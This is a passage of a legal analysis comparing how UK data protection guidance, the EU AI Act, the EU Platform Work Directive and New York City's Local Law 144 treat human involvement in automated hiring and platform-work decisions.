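The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025. It held video meetings with 16 and corresponded with the other 21. The employers described their processes and supplied documents such as privacy notices and impact assessments, and some demonstrated their tools from both the recruiter's and the candidate's side. From this material, the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 employers (43 per cent) were likely to be making solely automated decisions. It sent each of the 16 its reasons and recommendations, and all agreed to act on the recommendations.

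The figure is the ICO's judgement of evidence that employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that it did not audit or investigate them. It studied employers' processes rather than candidates' outcomes, so it could not count how many people software had rejected. The true proportion in this group could be higher, because employers had no reason to volunteer evidence against themselves. Many of the impact assessments the ICO reviewed fell short of the legal minimum, and some employers had not completed a full one before they started using applicants' data.

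An ICO case study shows how an employer could wrongly believe that a person was deciding. A manager sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had all their answers and clicked the button to reject them.

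One recruitment exercise can therefore contain both kinds of decision. An employer's description of its process may be accurate for the candidates it interviewed but wrong for those it rejected without an interview.

### The ICO's draft test

The ICO published its draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. For human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
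- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand how the system works, what its output means and where it can go wrong; and
- consider the data and other factors that led to the decision.

The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the employer to record what the reviewer did. The review must also come before the employer applies the decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

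Like the EU guidelines, the draft sets no minimum time per file and no expected rate of disagreement with the tool. It also uses "should" for the five criteria. The ICO usually uses "should" for its expectations and reserves "must" for legal requirements. An employer that missed one criterion could still argue that its review was meaningful overall.

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and final guidance was due that summer. On 13 November, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice will follow. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027, but that courts will have to take it into account once it does. Until then, employers are working from draft guidance that does not bind courts.

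### The recruiter who opens 50 of 700 files

Under both the ICO's approach and the EU guidelines, the recruiter in the 1,000-applicant example makes human decisions only about the 50 people whose files they open. Those decisions meet all five criteria only if the recruiter understands what the score measures.

The other 650 rejections are solely automated, since the ICO expressly includes cases where managers do not intervene at all. An older ICO draft, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, describes a similar case, in which a company ranks candidates by their automated test scores and eliminates the bottom half without a person considering their overall performance. The ICO called this unlawful under the old Article 22 unless an exception applied. The recruiter in the 1,000-applicant example eliminates a larger share of the ranked candidates, 93 per cent.

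The ICO accepts that software makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a human has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. On that basis, it does not treat the 300 knockout rejections as decisions. The employer's best argument for treating the top-50 cutoff the same way is that a person chose the number 50. This argument fails because "interview only from the top 50" does not identify anyone until the model has evaluated all 700 people.

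If the recruiter also read 20 applications picked at random from the bottom 650, those 20 applicants might receive a human decision, but the other 630 still would not. Glancing at all 650 would put the recruiter in the same position as the manager with the red candidates.

The employer can therefore have someone assess all 700 files properly or accept that the 650 rejections are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option is likely to be much cheaper. If one in ten of the 650 rejected applicants asked for human intervention, a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each of those 65 files in the time it takes to spend one minute on each of the 650.

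Those 65 people might get a better review than a hurried recruiter would have given them, but the other 585 would get none. Applicants would also struggle to know whether to ask for a review. In another of the ICO's recruitment examples, software that is 99.9 per cent accurate screens 20,000 applications against minimum criteria and wrongly eliminates about 20 suitable candidates. Those candidates can check themselves against the published criteria and object. The person in 600th place has no such criteria to check, because the employer rejected them for scoring lower than other applicants, whose files they cannot see.

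## What human oversight does the EU AI Act require in hiring?

The EU's AI Act will require employers that use a high-risk hiring tool to assign people to oversee it, even if a recruiter already makes every decision. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk that their intended use poses to people's safety and rights. Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, by contrast, an employer can avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having a person decide each case. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for hiring tools do not apply until 2 December 2027.

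### Which hiring tools are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas. Point 4 deals with employment, and its first part covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. (The second part covers the management of people already at work, including promotion and dismissal.)

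The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation on 19 May, give the most detailed interpretation of this list. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

According to the draft, only a tool's intended purpose determines whether it falls within the list. The vendor defines that purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and adding a human reviewer does not change it. One of the Commission's examples is a job-matching tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters, who can review, override or supplement its recommendations. The tool is still high-risk because the recruiters use its scores and rankings as a primary input.

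The Commission also classifies as high-risk a background-checking tool that gives each applicant a risk score. Employers may exclude "high risk" applicants before a caseworker opens the file. Human review is formally part of the process, but in practice it is close to nominal because the score heavily influences who advances.

In the Commission's view, a hiring tool can be high-risk even if its output does not decide who gets the job. It is enough that the output appreciably influences the process, for example by putting some applicants ahead of others. This threshold seems lower than the one in SCHUFA, where the bank had to draw "strongly" on the score, and it does not depend on one employer's habits. The model in the 1,000-applicant example is therefore high-risk whether the recruiter stops after 50 files or reads all 700. Law firms have noticed this. Popescu (2026), in *The EU's New "High-Risk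 AI" Rulebook*, warns companies that calling a tool "assistive" or "human-in-the-loop" will not automatically exempt it.

Some hiring-related software falls outside point 4. The Commission's examples include a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements and an assistant that helps candidates tailor their CVs. Point 4 also covers only AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate output, so a fixed knockout rule may not count.

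General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because a recruiter can paste CVs into one that its vendor never designed for hiring. If the vendor presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat hiring as part of its intended purpose. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's own examples promote them. If the vendor has consistently excluded hiring and an employer uses the chatbot to screen applications anyway, the employer may take on the vendor's legal obligations.

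### The four exemptions

A vendor can exempt a tool on the Annex III list if the tool meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). The conditions exist because a tool that meets one does not normally have a material influence on the decision. The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

A tool can qualify for the exemption by performing a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews. Checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register also counts, because the only possible results are "confirmed" and "not confirmed". The exemption also covers software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen. It no longer applies if the software chooses the qualifications itself, or compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates.

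The second condition is that the tool improves the result of completed human work. For example, software could tidy the wording of a recruiter's finished interview assessment or flag a contradiction in it, but it must not change the candidate's position. A tool that reread the applications a recruiter had rejected and proposed a different shortlist would fail this condition because it would replace the recruiter's result instead of refining it.

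Software that detects patterns in past decisions can also be exempt, such as a tool that checks anonymised records of completed recruitment exercises for signs of bias. The vendor must not intend the tool to replace or influence the original human assessment "without proper human review". The Commission takes "proper" to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that also considers what the first assessor took into account, so a tool designed to let managers approve corrections without reading them would not qualify. This is the only one of the four conditions whose wording includes human review.

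The last condition covers preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format or sorting degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight. The Commission excludes any tool intended to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. Vendors of scoring tools may still want to rely on this condition, since SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores.

The line between exempt and high-risk software is still unclear in places. The draft exempts software that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. But it treats a sourcing tool as high-risk if it uses criteria recruiters enter, such as years of experience, to produce a shortlist from online profiles and CV databases. A recruiter who searches the exempt software for "five years' experience" also gets a list that leaves some people out. The difference is presumably whether the software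 only finds what the recruiter typed or judges how well each person matches. Many search functions do some of both, so a vendor could in good faith classify its product either way.

The Commission is firmer about vendors that split a product into parts, such as a CV reader, a matching module and a sorting module, and claim an exemption for each. It treats the parts as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

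### Why a tool that profiles people is always high-risk

A tool that profiles people does not qualify for any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, the automated evaluation of people from their personal data. The exemptions are meant for software that leaves the assessment to someone else, and profiling is itself an assessment.

The vendor of a model that scores CVs for suitability therefore cannot exempt it, even if the model plays a very limited role or an excellent recruiter makes the final decision. Grouping applicants by age or height is not necessarily profiling if the software draws no conclusions about the applicants.

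A hiring tool can lose its exemption by profiling people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The tool might have qualified for the exemption for detecting decision patterns if it didn't profile the recruiters.

The exemptions will therefore matter mainly for tools that schedule, store, convert and check. They should rarely help vendors of tools that score or rank applicants.

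### The vendor's self-assessment

The vendor decides for itself whether an exemption applies and needs nobody's approval. Before it puts the tool on the market, it must document four things:

- the tool's intended purpose;
- why the tool falls within Annex III;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why; and
- why it does not profile anyone.

The vendor must also register the tool in an EU database, where employers can check before buying which products claim an exemption. The vendor must show the assessment on request to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that enforces the Act.

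An exemption releases both the vendor and the employer from the high-risk duties, so the vendor's judgement can leave the employer with no duty of oversight. Authorities can overrule that judgement and fine a vendor that misclassified its tool to avoid the rules, but they first have to examine the tool. They can use the register to find exempt tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, reduced the information that vendors of these tools must enter, but its recitals still describe registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. A vendor that wrongly believes its product falls outside Annex III altogether will not appear in this part of the register.

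### What the vendor must build and the employer must do

Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems. The vendor must build the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it;
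- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular case not to use the tool, or to disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- interrupt the tool with a "stop" button or something similar.

For a tool that ranks CVs, the vendor might provide a screen that explains why the applicant in 600th place scored low and a control that lets the recruiter move that person up. A tool that hid everyone below 50th place would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because a recruiter cannot reverse a result they never see. But Article 14 only requires the vendor to make it possible to open the 600th CV, and does not require anyone to open it.

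Article 26 sets out the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the tool works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the tool puts people's fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authority.

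Employers must also tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. They must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace. (Article 86 separately gives some people a right to an explanation of an individual decision.) Vendors and employers that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

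Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the person who supervises a hiring tool to have competence and authority. Under the WP251 guidelines on the GDPR, the person who takes part in deciding about an applicant should have similar competence and authority.

### What the Act leaves open

Neither article requires a person to decide each case, or sets a minimum time for reviewing an application or a rate at which overseers should override the tool.

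Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. An organisation normally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system's logs must identify those people. The EU's legislators could have required a similar human check of every rejection by a hiring tool, but did not.

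In the 1,000-applicant example, the employer could appoint an experienced HR specialist who understands the model and has the power to suspend it. The specialist might read a random 35 of the 700 ranked applications to check whether the scores make sense. At five minutes each, this would take about three hours, instead of about 58 hours for all 700. This arrangement could well be adequate oversight under the AI Act, even though humans would have read hardly any of the 650 rejected applicants' files.

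The AI Act applies alongside data protection law, so the employer would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for the rejections that nobody reviewed.

### Are the duties too vague or too heavy?

One argument that the duties are too vague is that the Act requires oversight to be "effective" but does not define how to measure that. An employer could give a recruiter an hour's training, put a warning about automation bias on the screen and install a stop button that nobody presses. A regulator might suspect that this recruiter approves everything, but would struggle to identify where the employer broke the law. Article 14 also requires the vendor only to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, and people can be aware of it without resisting it.

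The EU intended technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. A vendor that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they had by then published only one such standard, on vendors' quality management, and were still developing the rest. The European Commission also plans guidelines on the duties themselves, since its May 2026 draft covers only classification.

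The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate, and there are good reasons for this. If overseers had to override 5 per cent of results, some would reverse sound ones to meet the quota, and a sensible reading time for a graduate scheme would be far too short for the search for a finance director. Articles 14 and 26 also never expressly require an employer to test whether its overseers notice mistakes. The objections to fixed numbers do not explain this omission, because an employer could run such a test without one by planting a few wrongly scored applications among the real ones.

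Those who find the duties too heavy have had more success. The European Union accepts in the recitals to its 2026 amending regulation that compliance has been more burdensome than expected. The regulation also weakened Article 4, which had placed a general duty on vendors and employers to ensure that their staff understand AI. They now only have to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", partly because the stricter duty put an extra burden on smaller businesses. Article 26 contains a separate training requirement for people who oversee high-risk tools.

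This complaint is strongest for a small employer that fills a few vacancies a year. To use a CV-ranking product, it will need a trained overseer, a way to monitor the tool, stored logs and notices for applicants, and it may decide that the product is not worth the trouble. But the vendor does the expensive technical work and can spread the cost over all its customers, and in a small company the recruiter who already reads the applications can be the overseer. For a large employer, a few hours of sampling is little compared with the time the tool saves.

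The complaints that the requirements are vague and that they are burdensome also have a common cause. The recitals attribute the unexpected burden to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and compliance assessment procedures, not to human oversight itself. A vendor that cannot tell how much oversight is enough may document far more than it needs to, while a less careful one may do very little and hope that no authority objects. Clearer standards would spare the first vendor unnecessary work and make it harder for the second to do too little. On this evidence, the case for delaying the duties until the standards exist was reasonable, but the case for reducing them was much weaker.

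### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk duties for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed regardless of whether the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

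A month after the change, The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) still gave August 2026 as the start date. It also said that an AI system would not be allowed to make a final hiring decision without a qualified human, but Articles 14 and 26 contain no such rule. The closest rule in EU law is the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions.

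A few parts of the AI Act already affect hiring. The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, so the ban probably covers a video interview tool that infers nervousness from an applicant's face. It does not cover software that infers mood from typed answers, because text is not biometric data.

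Since 2 August 2026, vendors must also ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot, which must display a notice at the start of the conversation. An AI interviewer would need a similar notice, but a model that scores CVs in the background would not, because the applicant never interacts with it. Until December 2027, an applicant who wants to know whether such a model scored them has to rely on the GDPR.

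Even then, the new duties will not reach every hiring tool. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, this assessment applies to each type and model of system. A vendor could therefore launch a scoring model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and perhaps keep selling it in 2028 without the oversight features that a new competitor must provide. Its customers would not need to appoint overseers either. The European Commission expects systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline.

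Hiring software changes often, so many products may lose this protection quickly. But it is unclear whether retraining a model on new CVs counts as a significant design change, and vendors will have a reason to argue that it does not. While that argument succeeds, applicants rejected by an older tool will depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, under which the employer can still claim that a person made the decision.

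## Which decisions does the EU Platform Work Directive reserve for people?

The GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions has exceptions, and the AI Act requires people to oversee a hiring tool but does not require them to decide anything. The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter for people who get work through apps and websites. A human must make any decision to suspend or close such a person's account. The directive gives much less protection to someone whose application a platform rejects.

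### Who the directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines a digital labour platform as one that provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organises paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. Food delivery and ride-hailing apps fit this definition, and so can platforms for cleaning, care work or translation.

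A website that only displays job advertisements falls outside the definition because it doesn't organise the work. An ordinary employer like the one in the 1,000-applicant example also falls outside it, however much software it uses to hire. But Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that the definition may cover many companies that don't think of themselves as gig-economy businesses, if they provide services through an app and use automated systems to organise the work.

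A "person performing platform work" is anyone who does such work under a contract with the platform or an intermediary, whatever the contract calls them. "Platform workers" are those among them who have an employment relationship, or whom the law treats as having one. Most of the rules on algorithms also protect people outside this smaller group, since software can cut off a self-employed courier's income as easily as an employee's.

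### Systems that "take or support" decisions

The directive defines automated decision-making systems as systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect people performing platform work. Its examples include decisions about recruitment, pay, work assignments and account suspensions.

Because the directive also covers software used to "support" decisions, a platform has the same duties to inform people, explain decisions and reconsider them whether its software closes accounts by itself or flags them for an employee to close. This removes the incentive under Article 22 of the GDPR to add a human step to avoid the rules. The directive also sets no minimum degree of influence, whereas the SCHUFA test depends on whether someone draws "strongly" on a score.

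### Information and limits on data

Platforms must tell people in writing which automated systems they use and what kinds of decisions those systems make or support. They must also disclose the main parameters, their relative importance, and the grounds for restricting an account or refusing payment. They must give a courier a concise version of this information by the courier's first working day, and the courier can ask for the full version at any time.

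People in a recruitment or selection procedure must receive this information before the procedure starts, but only about the systems used in it. An applicant might learn, for example, that software ranks candidates mainly by availability and distance from the city centre. This general description doesn't explain why the software gave a particular applicant a low rank.

From the start of recruitment, Article 7 also bans platforms from using automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state, or to infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, disability or trade union membership. Unlike the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, this ban also covers mood inferred from typed answers. It is less clear whether it covers personality tests, which may not measure a psychological "state". Human review is no defence to a breach of Article 7, because the ban applies to the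 data processing regardless of who makes the decision.

### Oversight by people who can override

Under Article 10, platforms must oversee their automated systems and evaluate the effect of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions.

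The directive also protects these staff from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. The AI Act's oversight duties include no such protection. A reviewer who keeps reinstating couriers takes up the platform's time and may annoy its fraud team. Reviewers who expect to be punished for overriding decisions are unlikely to use their formal authority to do so.

If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed people's rights, the platform must take the necessary steps to prevent such decisions in future. Where appropriate, it must modify the system or stop using it.

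The delivery company Wolt objected to similar duties in a draft of Estonia's law. ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped* reports that the company wanted the law to require "regular" instead of "continuous" oversight, and to require changes to a faulty system only after other measures had been exhausted. Wolt had a fair point about "continuous", a word that Article 10 doesn't use. Its second request would have weakened the directive, which treats changing the system as one of the steps a platform may need to take, not as a last resort.

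### Decisions that a person must take

Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, and any other decision "of equivalent detriment". It has no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

According to the recitals, "restricting" an account covers any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including their access to assignments. A platform that leaves a courier's account open but stops sending orders may therefore have restricted it. It is less clear whether a low score that only reduces the number of orders has the same effect.

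The article does not define what it means for a human being to take a decision. It expressly requires the staff who oversee the systems to have competence and authority, but does not expressly require this of the person who decides to close an account. If software flagged 200 couriers for suspected fraud and an employee selected all 200 names and clicked "deactivate", the platform could claim that a human took 200 decisions.

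That argument should fail for the reason Uber lost in Amsterdam, where the court found that staff played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions. The platform also has less to gain from it than an employer has under Article 22. If a court accepted the click as a decision, the platform would have complied with Article 10(5) but would still owe all 200 couriers written reasons, and a review to any who asked.

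### Reasons, review and correction

Article 11 gives people performing platform work a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

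The person can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks, compared with the month normally allowed under the GDPR. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

A platform that learns from a review that its decision was unlawful may already have missed the deadline for correcting it. The platform has two weeks from the request for review to reply, but the two weeks for correction run from the decision itself. If a platform closes an account on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March.

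Article 11 is titled "Human review", but its text does not expressly require that a person carry out the review, or that the reviewer be someone other than the original decision-maker. The title and recitals strongly suggest a human reviewer, though national laws would ideally state this explicitly.

Article 11 excludes self-employed people who are "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms, broadly those who offer services to consumers through a platform. That regulation has its own complaint rules. The exclusion doesn't apply to Article 10(5), so a person must still make any decision to close a business user's account.

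### What a rejected applicant gets

| Rule | Applying to a platform | Already working through it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Information about automated systems (Article 9) | Yes, before selection starts | Yes, by the first working day |
| Decision by a person (Article 10) | Not expressly | Yes, for restriction, suspension, termination or equivalent harm |
| Explanation, reasons and review (Article 11) | Not expressly | Yes, except for business users |

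The directive entitles a courier who loses their account, even a day after starting, to a human decision, written reasons and a review within two weeks of asking. It entitles an applicant rejected by the platform's software only to the general information they should have received beforehand.

An applicant could argue that a human must also make the decision to refuse someone an account. The directive's definition of automated decision-making systems refers to decisions affecting the "recruitment" of people performing platform work, which suggests that "people performing platform work" includes applicants. Refusing someone an account also does much the same harm as closing it.

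The better reading is that the directive's rights to human involvement do not cover rejected applicants. Platform work requires a contract, which a rejected applicant never had. Articles 7 and 9 expressly extend to recruitment, which would be unnecessary if every right in the directive already covered applicants. Rejected applicants therefore still depend on Article 22 of the GDPR, though the information they received at the start of recruitment may help them challenge a platform's claim that a person made the decision.

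### Most countries missed the deadline

*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four member states had missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to implement the directive. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

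The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline for implementing the directive to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. But a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until national law implements it. For now, a courier in Berlin whose account is closed by software has to rely on the GDPR and existing German law.

Italy's Legislative Decree 208/2026 took effect on the day of the deadline. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) reports that an automated deactivation is void under the decree, a stronger sanction than any in the directive. Platforms have 15 days to give a written explanation on request and 14 days to answer a request for review. Reviewers must be staff with suitable skills and autonomy who can change or reject the decision, according to Key4biz's *Rider, in arrivo le tutele* (2026).

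But the decree also lets software deactivate an account for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud or blocking unauthorised access. There is a good practical reason for this, because a thief could misuse a stolen account before a person reviews the case. However, a deactivated courier can lose three days' pay, and the rule is hard to reconcile with Article 10(5), which covers suspensions of any length and has no security exception.

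Estonia adopted only the minimum the directive requires, after lobbying by Wolt and its competitor Bolt. ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers* reports that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and that platforms must respond to requests for review within 14 days. Unions had wanted broader collective protections.

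Poland's draft goes well beyond the minimum on employment status, but it was still a draft when the deadline passed. Interia's opinion article *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* notes that the draft received more than 700 comments and that the ministry could not say when it would go to the cabinet.

### The Foodinho decisions

National data protection authorities enforce the directive's rules on algorithms where those rules concern data protection. Italy's authority, the Garante, had already examined human involvement at a platform under the GDPR in two decisions against Foodinho, which runs the delivery service Glovo in Italy.

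In June 2021 the Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. The company gave each rider an "excellence" score, based partly on ratings from customers and restaurants, and riders with higher scores could book shifts first. Riders with low scores had fewer shifts to choose from, even if nobody had decided to dismiss them. The Garante treated this as automated decision-making with significant effects. It found that Foodinho had no proper procedure for riders to reach a person, give their side or contest the result. It gave the company 60 days to start correcting the breaches and another 90 to finish changing its algorithms.

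A Milan court annulled the fine as excessive, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in September 2023.

The second decision followed the death of a Glovo rider in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After he died, the company sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for failing to comply with its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. The Garante again found that the excellence score and the automated assignment of orders lacked adequate safeguards, including for human intervention. It ordered the company to rewrite its messages about blocked and deactivated accounts, and prohibited further use of riders' facial recognition data.

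In these decisions, the regulator examined not only formal dismissals but also the ranking that determines who gets work. We learn less from them about nominal review than from the Uber judgment, because Foodinho's main failure was that riders had no effective way to reach a person. The repeated finding suggests that a fine and an order may not be enough to make a platform build a working review procedure.

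Sky TG24 reports that fines under Italy's new decree normally range from €3,000 to €10,000, rising to €60,000 for some violations that affect at least 50 workers. These are much smaller than the GDPR's maximum fines, which the directive separately applies to breaches of Articles 7 to 11, so the Garante's powers are the greater threat to a large platform. Key4biz's *Più tutele per rider e lavoratori gestiti da piattaforme digitali* (2026) summarises the Garante's opinion on the draft decree, which warned that the Garante and the labour inspectorate could both punish the same failure of human oversight. The Garante asked for a clause to coordinate the two sets of penalties or absorb one into the other. If the smaller penalty absorbed the larger, a platform might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to employ reviewers.

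## Why does New York City's hiring law reach so few employers?

New York City's law applies only if the software's influence on a decision passes a threshold, and in practice each employer judges whether its own tool does. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, covers software that supports a decision, however small its influence. The city's law, *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to it. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

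### What the law requires

An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. These requirements apply to jobs based at least partly at a New York City office and to remote jobs associated with one. The employer is responsible for meeting them even if the vendor arranges the audit.

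The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two. If the tool passes or fails applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives an example in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A CV-screening tool selects 52 per cent of white applicants and 44 per cent of Black applicants, so the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

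Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit reveals a large gap can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although discrimination law still applies.

At least ten business days before using a tool, employers must also tell applicants who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. In comments published on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year, objected that the wait would prolong staff shortages. The department's later guidance largely removes this problem by allowing an employer to put one general notice on its careers page, wait ten business days once, and then use the tool for every later vacancy.

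The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### No right to a human reviewer

The statute requires the notice to allow an applicant to "request an alternative selection process or accommodation". The department's rules expressly state that employers don't have to provide an alternative process, so an applicant can ask for a person to assess the application but has no right to it under this provision. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus and background-checking companies, had asked the department to confirm that employers don't have to provide an alternative.

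The applicant ranked 600th in the 1,000-applicant example could therefore ask for a person to read their CV, and the employer could refuse. Other laws may require an adjustment, for example for a disability, but otherwise an applicant who objects to the software can only decide not to apply. Local Law 144 also gives rejected applicants no right to have the decision reconsidered. Under the law, human involvement in hiring matters only for deciding whether the law applies.

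### The "substantially assist" test

To fall under the law, a tool must first use machine learning or a similar technique to issue a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking. Software that only transcribes an interview doesn't issue one.

The employer must then use the output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's rules, an employer does this if it:

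- relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

The law covers screening at any stage, not only the final decision, so the employer in the 1,000-applicant example isn't exempt just because a hiring manager chose the successful candidate. The recruiter opened the top 50 files solely because of their rank, so the first alternative applies. It would also apply if the recruiter selected the other 650 names and clicked "reject" after considering only their scores.

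The second alternative is easier to avoid. Suppose an employer scores each applicant out of 100 by combining the tool's score with a recruiter's rating of the CV and a manager's rating of written answers. The pass mark is 60. One applicant gets 20 from the tool and 70 from each of the two people.

| Weight of the tool's score | Weight of each human rating | Applicant's total | Result | Does the tool outweigh every other criterion? |
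|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 50 | Rejected | Yes |
| One third | One third | 53.3 | Rejected | No |
| 20% | 40% | 60 | Passes | No |

Both people rated this applicant above the pass mark, so the tool's low score causes the rejection in the first two rows. The employer needs a bias audit in the first row but can avoid one in the second by making the weights equal. The applicant would not pass until the tool's weight fell to 20 per cent.

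The applicant could argue that the tool "overruled" two favourable human ratings, which would bring the second row under the third alternative. The employer can fairly reply that neither person reached a conclusion about whether the applicant should pass, since each only supplied a number for the total. The second alternative would also have little purpose if any low score that changed the result counted as overruling.

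Whether the law applies can even depend on how the employer counts its criteria. If the tool's score has a weight of 45 per cent and a recruiter's overall rating has 55 per cent, the recruiter's rating weighs more. If the employer splits that rating equally between experience and written answers, each has a weight of 27.5 per cent and the tool's score outweighs each of them, even though the recruiter may have done exactly the same work.

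A criterion's stated weight also differs from its influence on the result. If the recruiter and the manager each gave all 700 applicants a rating of 70, the tool's score would determine the whole ranking even with a weight of one third. The department could argue that nobody "considered" ratings that never varied, so the employer relied solely on the tool. But it would need to see the ratings to make that argument, and the rules don't explain how to measure weight.

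Talogy, a company that sells hiring assessments, asked the department a related question in 2022. *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* includes Talogy's example of a total score based 90 per cent on a panel interview and 10 per cent on a machine-learning tool. As the final rule is worded, that tool doesn't meet the second alternative.

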